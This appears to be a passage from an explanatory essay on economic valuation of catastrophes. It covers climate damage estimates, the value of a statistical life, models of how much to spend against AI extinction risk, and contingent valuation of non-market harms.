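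*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses both kinds of damage function. At 3°C of warming, one reduces output by about 2.1% and the other reduces annual growth by about 0.6%. If the 0.6% means percentage points, output after 50 years would be about a quarter lower than without the warming.

Kopits and colleagues, most of whom work at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), report that recent studies increasingly find an effect between these extremes, in which growth suffers for some years and then recovers. Projected losses are much smaller if the effect on growth is even slightly less than permanent. When they ran several studies' results through the same climate and economic projections, US losses in 2100 ranged from 0.4% to 3.4% of output, a lower and narrower range than the original papers reported. They also describe how Newell and colleagues tried 800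 plausible versions of the relationship between temperature and growth, found that the projected losses varied widely, and concluded that the data do not show a statistically significant effect of temperature on global growth.

Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, argue that these studies measure the wrong temperature. A comparison between countries usually removes anything that affects all of them in the same year. This prevents a worldwide recession from looking like the effect of a hot year, but it also removes any damage that a warmer planet does everywhere at once. Bilal and Känzig therefore used the average temperature of the whole planet, oceans included. They isolated its unexpected rises and falls, which come from causes such as volcanic eruptions and El Niño, and tracked world output over the following decade. Their two datasets cover 173 countries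 from 1960 to 2019 and 43 countries from 1860.

In the January 2026 version of their paper, Bilal and Känzig estimate that a temporary 1°C shock to global temperature reduces world output by 14% after six years in the larger dataset, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 22%. A permanent 1°C rise reduces it by more than 20%. They put the social cost of carbon above $1,200 a ton, with an interval of $399 to $2,015. When they apply the same method to each country's own temperature, they get $149, which is not statistically different from zero. They attribute about half of the global effect to more frequent heat, drought, wind and heavy rain, which follow global temperature more closely than local temperature.

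The headline figures in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* have changed between versions. Harvard Gazette (2024) reported a social cost of carbon of $1,056 a ton. A later 2024 version gave $1,367, with a 12% loss of output per degree of warming. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in 2026.

The main difficulty with this approach is that there is no unaffected world for comparison, so if a warm year coincides with an oil crisis, their effects are hard to separate. Kopits and colleagues left the study out of their comparison because time-series methods make it harder to control for other changes over time. Bilal and Känzig did control for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, and got similar results for several periods. They also concede that their result, like earlier ones, assumes that the relationship holds for larger and longer-lasting changes than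 those in the data.

### The retracted *Nature* paper

The most publicized estimate of this period had a more basic problem. *The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024) used 40 years of data from more than 1,600 regions to project that average income would be 19% lower within 26 years than without climate change, whatever happened to emissions. The press reported this as a cost of $38 trillion a year by 2049. The paper also projected a 62% loss of world output by 2100. A correction in June 2024 fixed how some tables displayed percentages and did not affect the results.

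In August 2025, *Nature* published two critiques of the study. In one, Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang found that data from Uzbekistan had an outsized influence on the results. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), the original researchers had converted the country's figures for 1995 to 1999 at the wrong exchange rate, which created a large artificial jump when the data switched to a different source in 2000. Townhall reports that removing Uzbekistan lowered the projected loss for 2100 from 62% to 23%.

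The second critique, by Schötz (2025) in *Matters Arising*, argued that Kotz and colleagues had underestimated the uncertainty in their results. Neighboring regions tend to have good and bad years together, so 1,600 regions provide much less independent evidence than 1,600 unrelated regions would. Schötz argued that the results were not statistically significant after a proper correction for this.

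Kotz and colleagues accepted most of this and revised the analysis. Their estimate of the mid-century loss fell from 19% to 17%, and its likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. The revision also added controls that make the model less sensitive to unusual data, so the small change in the central estimate does not show that the data error was harmless. *Nature* considered the changes too large for a correction, and the researchers retracted the paper on December 3, 2025, planning to submit a new version. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still ignored correlations between distant regions with close economic ties.

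By then other institutions had used the results. Pielke (2025), in *Too Big to Fail*, criticizes a network of central banks for building them into its climate scenarios. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* replies that the threat remains even if the size of the damage is disputed. Both points are reasonable, but the estimate falls by almost two thirds when one small economy is left out, so it was never precise enough to use in pricing a loan or a regulation.

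The table lists the central estimates. The losses are for different amounts of warming and different dates, so only the last column allows a direct comparison.

| Estimate | Evidence | Loss of output | Social cost of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-2023 (Barrage and Nordhaus) | Survey of studies, plus allowances | 3.1% at 3°C | $66 |
| Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, 2015 | Countries' warm and cool years | 23% by 2100 | Not given |
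| Kotz and colleagues, retracted | Regional weather and income | 19% by 2049, 62% by 2100 | Not given |
| Bilal and Känzig, 2026 version | Countries' own temperatures | About 3% per 1°C | $149 |
| Bilal and Känzig, 2026 version | Global temperature | Over 20% per 1°C | Over $1,200 |

### Omitted harms and tipping points

None of these figures covers everything that climate change might damage. Barrage and Nordhaus note that the studies behind DICE generally leave out species loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest. Studies of output, by contrast, cover every market without having to list each one, but they omit non-market harms, including deaths.

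Omitting harms can substantially lower a damage estimate. Kopits and colleagues estimate that a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2030 does $10 to $65 of damage to the United States, counting only lost US output. Adding deaths from heat, cold and wildfire smoke raises the range to $46 to $99, which still leaves out other harms. Ecological losses raise the further question of how to value a good that may become more valuable as it gets scarcer.

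Tipping points are hard to fit into a smooth curve. Suppose that crossing some threshold would cost 10% of output, and that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2°C and 6°C. The expected loss is then 2.5% at 3°C and 5% at 4°C, rising steadily with temperature even though the actual loss would come all at once. This smoothing is correct for calculating an average, but a government that looks only at the curve would not know that the actual loss will be either zero or 10%, or that it might be permanent.

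Allowing for catastrophe raises the average estimate of the social cost of carbon and makes it less certain. Frank reports results from a 2011 study by Simon Dietz, who used the PAGE model with fat-tailed climate risks and capped losses at 99% of consumption. In one case with a low discount rate, the mean was $445 a ton, but the 5th percentile was $21 and the 95th was $1,862.

### The official US position

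The US government no longer has an official social cost of carbon. Under President Biden, the figure was $190 a ton (Chemnick, 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*). In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that disbanded the group that produced government-wide estimates and withdrew its guidance. The White House followed with instructions to agencies on May 5, 2025.

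Those instructions, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025), tell agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a law plainly requires it, and expect the cases that call for a dollar figure to be "few to none." They say an agency should not put a dollar value on emissions even when a court ruling requires it to estimate their quantity. The stated reason is that the dollar figures are too uncertain, and that weighing them against firmer costs would lead to bad decisions. The listed uncertainties include economic growth, new technology and the discount rate, which economists also debate. They also include whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which climate scientists regard as settled.

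The EPA applied this approach in February 2026, when it repealed greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. It estimated that Americans would gain up to $1 trillion over 25 years, without counting the cost of the extra emissions. The agency argued that the rule's effect on global temperature would be smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in August 2026, estimates instead that repealing the standards for cars and other light vehicles will cost society at least $700 billion through 2050. Part of the gap comes from a separate disagreement over how to count drivers' fuel savings.

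### False precision and the implicit zero

Pindyck has made the best-known academic case against relying on these models. In work from 2013 onward, he argued that their damage functions have almost no basis in theory or data, and that their output gives policymakers an unjustified impression of precision. An estimate of $66 a ton looks more scientific when it comes from a model than when a person guesses it, although the model's result may depend on an equally arbitrary choice of curve. The comparison of damage at 6°C and the effect of one country's data on the *Nature* paper both support this criticism.

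Pindyck still calculated a social cost of carbon later, using a survey that asked experts about the chance of very bad outcomes and the emission cuts needed to prevent them. The critic of SaferAI's models suggested a similar approach for cybercrime. Pindyck's objection to the detailed model is therefore narrower than the objection in the White House guidance, which applies to any dollar figure.

Modelers reply that leaving a harm out of a cost-benefit calculation prices it at zero, which is just as precise and almost certainly wrong. Resources for the Future accepts that a single rule has little effect on global temperature, but points out that small effects add up over many rules and that analysts can report the uncertainty along with the estimate. Barrage and Nordhaus follow the same reasoning when they add 0.5% of output for effects they cannot measure. Some modelers now show the uncertainty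 by running several damage functions. For example, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses both level and growth effects.

Whether a rough number is good enough depends on the decision. A measure that cuts emissions for $20 a ton is worth taking at every worldwide estimate given above, and would be rejected only if emissions were priced at zero. The modelers are right in this case, since their disagreement does not affect the choice. Bilal and Känzig cite an average cost of $80 a ton for actual policies. A measure at that cost is not worth taking under the $66 estimate from DICE-2023, but it is under their $149 or the Biden administration's $190. For a measure that costs $500 a ton, the answer depends on whether we accept the global-temperature study or an unusually low discount rate, and Pindyck's warning applies in full.

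### What climate economists have that AI researchers lack

Even the least reliable of these estimates has two inputs that no model of AI risk can match. The first is temperature, a measured cause of the harm. Thermometers have recorded it on the same scale since the nineteenth century, and a degree will mean the same thing in 2100. Researchers who model AI risk have used benchmark scores instead, but a benchmark measures performance on only one set of tasks. Once an AI system can solve all 40 tasks in Cybench, later systems cannot score higher, even if they are much more dangerous.

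The second input is decades of small variations in temperature, which differ between countries and have causes unrelated to the economy. AI capability has mostly gone up, and a new system can become available in much of the world at almost the same time, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Bilal and Känzig face the same difficulty, but they have 160 years of data, while AI researchers have only a few. Researchers could compare countries or industries that adopt AI at different speeds. However, companies choose when to adopt AI, often for economic reasons, so a link between adoption and losses might reflect the kind of company that adopts early.

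Even with these inputs, economists have not settled the price of carbon, and the central estimates in the table range from $66 to more than $1,200. But the inputs do let them test the lower end of a damage function before extending it. Researchers could start doing the same for ransomware by recording yearly losses alongside what AI systems can do. They would have to choose the whole curve by judgment for the loss of human control over AI, including the lower end, which climate economists can measure.

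## Pricing deaths, from small risks to the loss of everyone

Damage functions for lost output leave out deaths, which would be most of the harm from an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI. Governments use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to price deaths when they decide whether a road barrier or a pollution limit is worth its cost. Weitzman adapted this measure to price the end of civilization.

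### What the value of a statistical life measures

EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide for the public, explains the value of a statistical life (VSL) with an imaginary survey of 100,000 people. On average, they would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying in the next year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and the lower risk would prevent one death on average, so their VSL is $10 million. At that rate, people would pay about $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk. The VSL is not what anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death.

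Economists estimate the VSL from surveys and from people's behavior, such as buying smoke alarms or taking dangerous jobs. Suppose two construction jobs are alike except that one pays $1,000 more a year and carries an extra one-in-10,000 annual risk of death. Workers who take the riskier job accept the added risk at a rate of $10 million per expected death. Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that US agencies rely mainly on wage studies and European agencies on surveys. Wage studies give an accurate rate only if workers know the risks and have a real choice of jobs.

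The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses a central value of $14.1 million per statistical life for 2026, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, 2026). Even for ordinary risks, the top of this range is more than three times the bottom. For road safety and similar projects, the Department of Transportation applies its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in which the latest figure is $14.2 million. The EPA recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts then update. Shulman and Thornley put the updated figure at about $12.2 million for 2021.

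In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules for fine particles and ozone (ABC News, 2026). The agency judged the estimates too uncertain, though its administrator said it would still consider lives saved. W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method more than four decades ago, warned that abandoning such figures would undermine the case for all health and safety regulation (Carrier Management, 2026). Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* rejects the agency's reasoning and points out that regulatory analysis has always involved uncertainty. The dispute resembles the one over the social cost of carbon, but economists have much better evidence on what people pay to avoid small risks of death than on the damage from 6°C of warming.

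### What to spend on preventing extinction

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the VSL to the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts with a VSL of $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000, because the VSL covers the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years. Spread over two decades, $100,000 is about 6% of income a year. Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

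The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. To find out how much to spend on measures that remove only part of it, Jones has society choose its spending x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where c is the consumption left after spending x, δ(x) is the probability of extinction, V is the welfare people get from the rest of their lives if they survive, and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending, one more dollar costs as much welfare now as it saves in expectation later:

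u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Multiplying both sides by x, dividing by u′(c) × c, and writing s for the share of income spent on safety gives

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the extinction risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones considers 0.01 a cautious guess. The value of life is the VSL divided by annual consumption, which is about 180 for a VSL of $10 million and consumption of $56,000. If the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so society should spend almost 1.8% of its income.

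In the full model, the effectiveness of spending depends on how much society has already spent. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, which is half of the possible reduction. The table shows how much Jones finds society should spend.

| Case | Share of GDP, each year for the period of risk |
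|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. It was zero in another 33%, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. By Jones's approximation, spending would not be worthwhile if the baseline risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or if the measures were only a fifth as effective.

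However, these percentages are too high for the model's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person at today's income. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at a VSL of $10 million. The discrepancy arises because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but income in ten-year periods, and compares them without converting the units. After conversion, the best level of spending in the baseline case is zero. Spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person for a reduction in risk worth $25,000, and the return on the first dollars is not much higher.

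With consistent units, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the lower of the median risk estimates was 5%. At that risk, the best amount to spend is 8.3% of GDP a year. The short formula still holds, but its 1.8% is a share of one year's income, not an annual rate for a decade.

The correction doesn't show that AI safety is a poor investment, because Jones assumed a level of effectiveness for the spending only as an illustration. In later slides, Jones suggests that spending $100 billion would be easy to justify. That is about $300 per American, which would be worth spending if it lowered the extinction risk by at least 0.003 percentage points. Whether $100 billion of safety research would lower the risk that much depends on facts about AI, not on the VSL.

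The result is finite because the model puts a finite price on extinction. Jones sets the welfare of the dead at zero, not minus infinity, and adds a constant chosen to match the VSL to the welfare of the living. Each person then loses only the value of their remaining life in an extinction, much as Weitzman's price λ limits the loss in the dismal theorem.

### How much extinction risk to accept

The same method can be used to decide whether to build a dangerous technology at all. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) presents a simple model which assumes that advanced AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for every year of use. Another year of AI is worth the risk if people value a year of life at less than ten times their annual consumption (10% divided by 1%). Americans currently value it at about six times. The multiple rises as people get richer, because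 extra consumption matters less to them, and they should stop using the AI when it reaches ten.

How soon that happens depends on relative risk aversion (η). With η = 1 (log utility), the multiple rises so slowly that people should run the AI for 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is 33%. With η = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk, and with η = 3, the accepted risk is 2%. But if the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the threshold falls from ten to five, below today's multiple of six, so people should not start at all, even with η = 1. Jones says both annual risks are made up.

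A richer model treats extinction as a one-time risk and includes growth of 2% a year without AI. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting for different benefits. The last column assumes that AI also cuts the annual mortality rate from 1% to 0.5%.

| Relative risk aversion (η) | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
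| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones later summarized the acceptable risk from growth alone as "2% or less" for an η of 2 or 3, but in this version of the paper only η = 3 gives a figure that low.

With η at 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption justifies little extra risk, because welfare has a ceiling and Americans are already fairly close to it. Longer lives justify more. In Jones's model, people discount future welfare by 1% a year for impatience and another 1% for the chance of dying. Halving mortality lowers the total from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the lifetime value of the same yearly welfare by a third. People would therefore accept up to a 25% chance of losing it all. Faster growth accounts for the rest of each figure in the last column.

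In this calculation, people would reject a 5% risk of extinction for great wealth but accept a 25% risk for better medicine. This seemingly odd result follows from counting extinction only as the death of each person now at risk. Someone who expects to die of cancer or heart disease has less to lose from a catastrophe, and whether anybody else survives makes no difference.

### From a small risk to everyone's death

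The simplest way to price extinction is to multiply the value of a statistical life (VSL) by the population. For 330 million Americans at $10 million each, the total is $3.3 quadrillion. Gilson (2026), in a Stanford article about Jones's work, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion, so the total is over 100 years of GDP. Nobody could pay that amount. The calculation takes the rate at which people pay to avoid small risks and assumes that it still applies to certain death.

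We can estimate where the rates stop applying. Suppose a life is worth 100 years of consumption, η is 2, and people must pay or receive compensation within one year. By the same formula as for Weitzman's λ, the most they would pay to remove a risk of death q is a share 100q/(1 + 100q) of the year's consumption. The smallest increase a they would accept for taking it on is given by

a/(1 + a) = 100q

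| Risk of death | Risk × value of life | Most they would pay | Least they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.99% | 1.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 9.1% | 11% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 33% | 100% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | no finite amount |
| 10% | 1,000% | 91% | no finite amount |

For a risk of one in 1,000, all three figures are close to 10%. The EPA notes that its rules typically reduce risks by up to one in 1,000 a year, so expected-loss pricing works reasonably well for risks of that size. For a risk of 1%, people would pay at most half a year's consumption to avoid it, but no amount of extra consumption would persuade them to accept it, because welfare rises toward a ceiling as consumption grows. The exact cutoff would change if people could spread the money over many years, but the two figures would still diverge as the risk grew.

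Whether to price AI risk by what people would pay to avoid it or by what they would accept as compensation for bearing it depends on who has the right to decide. The first measure applies if the public must buy its safety from AI companies, and the second applies if the companies need the public's permission to impose the risk. For a 1% risk of extinction, the choice between these measures matters more than any dispute about the correct VSL.

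The price also depends on income. HHS assumes the VSL rises in proportion to earnings. If the same assumption held between countries, the VSL in a country with a tenth of US income would be $1.4 million, and a million deaths there would count as much as 100,000 in the United States. Governments usually avoid this problem at home by using one value for everyone, as the EPA does. Using a global average would avoid it for an AI catastrophe, but would overstate what poor people could pay and understate what rich people would pay.

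Income also affects how much risk people are willing to accept. In Jones's simple model with η = 2, the average American values a year of life at six times their annual consumption. The figure is 2.5 times for someone who consumes half the average and 13 times for someone who consumes twice the average. If AI offers 10% growth at a 2% annual risk of extinction, only people whose figure is below five should want it, which includes the poorer group but not the other two. People can't choose their own level of extinction risk the way workers can choose safer or riskier jobs, because everyone faces the same risk.

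The VSL measures each person's own risk, so it cannot distinguish a disaster that is certain to kill a tenth of the population from a 10% chance that everybody dies, since each person has a 10% chance of death in both cases. Only the first disaster is certain to leave survivors who could rebuild. Jones acknowledges that many people would not treat the two as equal, and that accounting for this could lower the acceptable risk of extinction.

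### Broome's objection

The philosopher John Broome criticized the pricing of statistical lives in *Trying to Value a Life* (1978). Suppose a project gives each of a million people a one-in-a-million risk of death, and each would accept $10 to bear it. Cost-benefit analysis prices the expected death at $10 million. But if officials knew who was going to die, that person would probably refuse any amount of money, and the project would fail the cost-benefit test. Broome argued that the project causes a death in both cases, and that not knowing the victim's name is no reason to give that death a lower price.

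Economists, including James Buchanan, replied that the relevant values are the ones people hold when they choose, before anyone knows who will die. People accept small risks whenever they drive to a shop. A rule that gave every future victim a veto would also block most roads, bridges and hospitals, since large projects nearly always kill someone. These replies make a good case for using the VSL when everyone faces a similar small risk and shares the benefits. They are weaker if the people at risk gain nothing or never agreed to take part.

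The objection changes when the risk is extinction. A pollutant that gives each of 330 million people a one-in-a-million risk of death will almost certainly kill hundreds of them, and those people would refuse the risk if they knew they would be the ones to die. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction will most likely kill no one, so there is no hidden group of victims who would refuse. If extinction does happen, it kills everyone, including those who profited from the risk. The remaining problem is consent, because a few companies or governments can impose the risk on people who would have refused it at any price.

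### Why the prices of catastrophes do not add up

Even a correct price for one catastrophe can mislead if society faces several. Pindyck's objection that society can't spend 10% of output on each of 12 threats concerns the total budget. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that pricing each catastrophe separately can mislead even when the total spending is well within what society can afford.

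In their example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at some future date unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Consumption is otherwise 1, both now and then. Society can prevent either one by giving up a fixed share of consumption in both periods. With η = 2 and no discounting, welfare is

−(1/consumption now + 1/consumption later)

If society does nothing, consumption later is a quarter of its present level and welfare is −(1 + 4) = −5. Society would give up to 40% of consumption to prevent one catastrophe while the other remains. It would give up to 60%, not 80%, to prevent both, because each further sacrifice hurts more than the last.

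Now suppose preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, since its benefit is 40% of consumption. Preventing one raises welfare from −5 to −4.62, but preventing both raises it only to −4.73, so the best policy is to prevent just one.

The second catastrophe also makes the first more worth preventing. Society would pay 40% to avoid the first, but only 33% if there were no second, because people would then be richer and need the saved consumption less. An estimate for AI alone can therefore be too low as well as too high. When catastrophes cause deaths, the effect can be the opposite. Jones notes that other extinction risks could enter the model through the discount factor. This would reduce the value of preventing an AI catastrophe, because people who may die in a nuclear war anyway have less to gain from preventing one.

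Martin and Pindyck apply their method to seven threats, none of them AI, using rough numbers they call speculative. With η = 2, the amounts society would pay to prevent each threat separately add up to 46% of consumption, but it would pay only 34% to prevent all seven. It should prevent all but earthquakes and climate catastrophe, even though preventing either one alone would be worth the cost. With η = 4, it should prevent climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. To include deaths, Martin and Pindyck use the VSL to treat a given probability of death as equivalent to a loss of consumption five times as large.

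These interactions matter for projects that take a noticeable share of GDP. A program that costs 0.1% of GDP barely changes how much people value their remaining consumption, so a regulator can judge it in isolation.

### The case for spending more now

Shulman and Thornley use this to argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports far more spending on catastrophe prevention. They price a small reduction in the risk of global catastrophe rather than extinction as a whole, and they define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

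Their risk estimates come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who gives a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 100 years, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these give about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five out of nine people, so each American has about a 1% chance of being killed by one in the next ten years.

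Shulman and Thornley then consider a package of measures, including better vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the probability of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation has three steps:

- Each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
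- At a VSL of $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit is well above the cost, even though Shulman and Thornley chose a low VSL and a high discount rate. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if only they are counted. If the package reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are 20 times the cost at a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate.

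This argument avoids most of the difficulties with large risks. The package lowers each person's risk by about one in 1,800 and costs about $1,200 per American, both within the range where the VSL works well. A small change in the probability of a catastrophe can have a reasonable price even if the catastrophe as a whole is far too large to price.

The assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is the weak point. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Under their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points. In Jones's baseline model, $400 billion would lower the risk of extinction by less than 0.005 points, so Shulman and Thornley assume that spending is more than 20 times as effective. The two analyses use similar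 prices for a life, so whether the spending is worthwhile depends on which estimate of its effectiveness is used.

Critics also doubt the underlying risk estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in his essay series *Exaggerating the Risks* that the evidence for estimates like Ord's is thin. If the true risk were a tenth of what Shulman and Thornley assume, and the package removed the same proportion of it, the benefit would fall to about $65 billion, less than the package costs. Shulman and Thornley anticipate this objection and reply that rough estimates are good enough as long as the risk exceeds some low level. That is true of the cheaper measures. For example, they allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, which on their cautious assumptions would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of global catastrophe by one in 65,000.

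A single total for the package can hide such differences. The pandemic measures have separate support. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic of that size happens about once a century. Lowering the annual probability of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost. AI has no comparable record, so its part of the package depends almost entirely on judgment.

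### People who do not exist yet

Future people have no VSL because VSLs are estimated from job choices and survey answers, which don't exist for them. Analysts who count future people must choose how many to include and how much weight to give them. Jones adds one generation as large as the present one and values each member's life at twice the remaining life of an average American today. This triples the value of avoiding extinction and raises the recommended spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. With consistent units, the recommendation rises from zero to about 2.7% of GDP.

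There is no obvious reason to count only the loss of one generation. Longtermist philosophers argue that the loss of all future generations would be the worst part of extinction. Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to this argument but think it is too demanding to guide a democratic government. It implies that the present generation should accept extreme sacrifices, such as large cuts to medical care and pensions, for even tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject that.

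Lowering the discount rate, the usual way to give the future more weight, can justify either extreme caution or accepting a very high risk of extinction, depending on whether AI reduces mortality. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, people who value the future more are less willing to risk extinction for higher consumption, and the acceptable risk eventually falls to zero. But if AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because all future generations would also live longer.

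Shulman and Thornley propose to take future people into account through the preferences of people alive now. Many people would pay something for humanity's long-term survival, even if they got nothing in return. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilization. US agencies have used similar reasoning, for example by counting what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

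This gives future people a price, but one that depends heavily on how a survey describes the future. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills almost everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to assume that future life would be much better than today. Shulman and Thornley see this as a sign that longtermists could persuade many more people.

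## Harms that have no market price

Economists also use surveys to price goods that people value but nobody sells. AI could damage several of these goods, including self-government, privacy, people's control over their own decisions, trust in recordings as evidence, and languages or traditions that fall out of use. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites the Dutch welfare scandal, in which a risk-prediction system helped the state wrongly accuse thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. An expected loss can include the money these families lost, but the unequal treatment they suffered has no obvious price. Carpenter and colleagues name "non-commensurable harm" as a problem for advanced AI, yet their underwriters still estimate losses in money.

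### What people would pay or accept

Researchers using the revealed preference method infer a price from behavior. If houses near a park sell for $20,000 more than similar houses elsewhere, the difference is an estimate of what buyers will pay to live near it. Researchers could estimate the value of privacy in the same way, from sales of software that collects less data.

People's behavior reveals little about how much they value goods they hold in common. A voter might sell a single vote for $100, since one vote almost never decides an election. If 100 million voters did so, a buyer could control the country for $10 billion, even though those voters might want far more to give up elections altogether.

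Behavior also doesn't reveal what people would pay to protect places they will never visit. This mattered in court after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values Resulting from the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992) estimated the loss on the state's behalf. Interviewers described to 1,043 people across the country a program of escort ships that would prevent another such spill over the next ten years. They then asked each person how they would vote if the program cost their household a one-time tax of a randomly assigned amount. About two thirds voted for it at $10 and one third at $120. The median household would pay about $31, or $2.8 billion for 91 million households.

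In a later analysis, the researchers used the mean instead and got $4.9 billion to $7.2 billion, depending on the statistical method. The median shows whether a majority would support the tax, but the total value of the loss depends on the mean, which a few people willing to pay very large amounts can raise. Exxon settled the governments' claims in 1991 for about $1 billion.

Exxon also funded research that criticized contingent valuation. Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. In *Contingent Valuation* (1994), Diamond and Hausman took such results as evidence that people were expressing support for a good cause rather than pricing a specific item. Hanemann replied in *Valuing the Environment Through Contingent Valuation* (1994) that the survey had also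 described the losses as "much less than 1%," "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the birds, which sound almost alike.

A government panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded in 1993 that such surveys could give courts a starting point if they met strict conditions, including a yes-or-no vote on a stated cost. Economists still use them, and *Putting a Value on Injuries to Natural Assets* (Bishop et al., 2017) valued the damage from the 2010 BP oil spill at $17.2 billion. These surveys described a familiar kind of damage and a specific way to prevent it. But most respondents have never lost self-government, so their answers would probably depend heavily on how the survey described that loss, as they did in the survey on extinction.

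The panel recommended asking what people would pay, because asking what they would accept as compensation gives much higher figures. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 2002) compared 45 studies and found that people demanded about seven times as much to give up a good as they would pay to get it. The ratio was about 3 for ordinary private goods and 10 for public and non-market goods. *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (Winegar and Sunstein, 2019) found a larger gap for privacy. The median person would pay $5 a month to keep their data private, but wanted $80 a month to give companies access to it. For 200 million adults, privacy is worth $12 billion a year by the first measure and $192 billion by the second. Which measure to use depends on who holds the right to begin with, as it does for the risk of death.

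### Measurement, replacement and rights

Some philosophers argue that money can't measure these goods at all. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose someone can't decide between a job with more privacy and a job with higher pay. If another $100 in pay doesn't settle the matter, the two jobs were not exactly equal, and no exact sum equals the privacy. The privacy might still have a price range, since $100 might clearly be too little and $1 million clearly enough. But Raz thinks some goods don't allow even a range, because a person who would trade a friend for money, whatever the amount, has misunderstood friendship.

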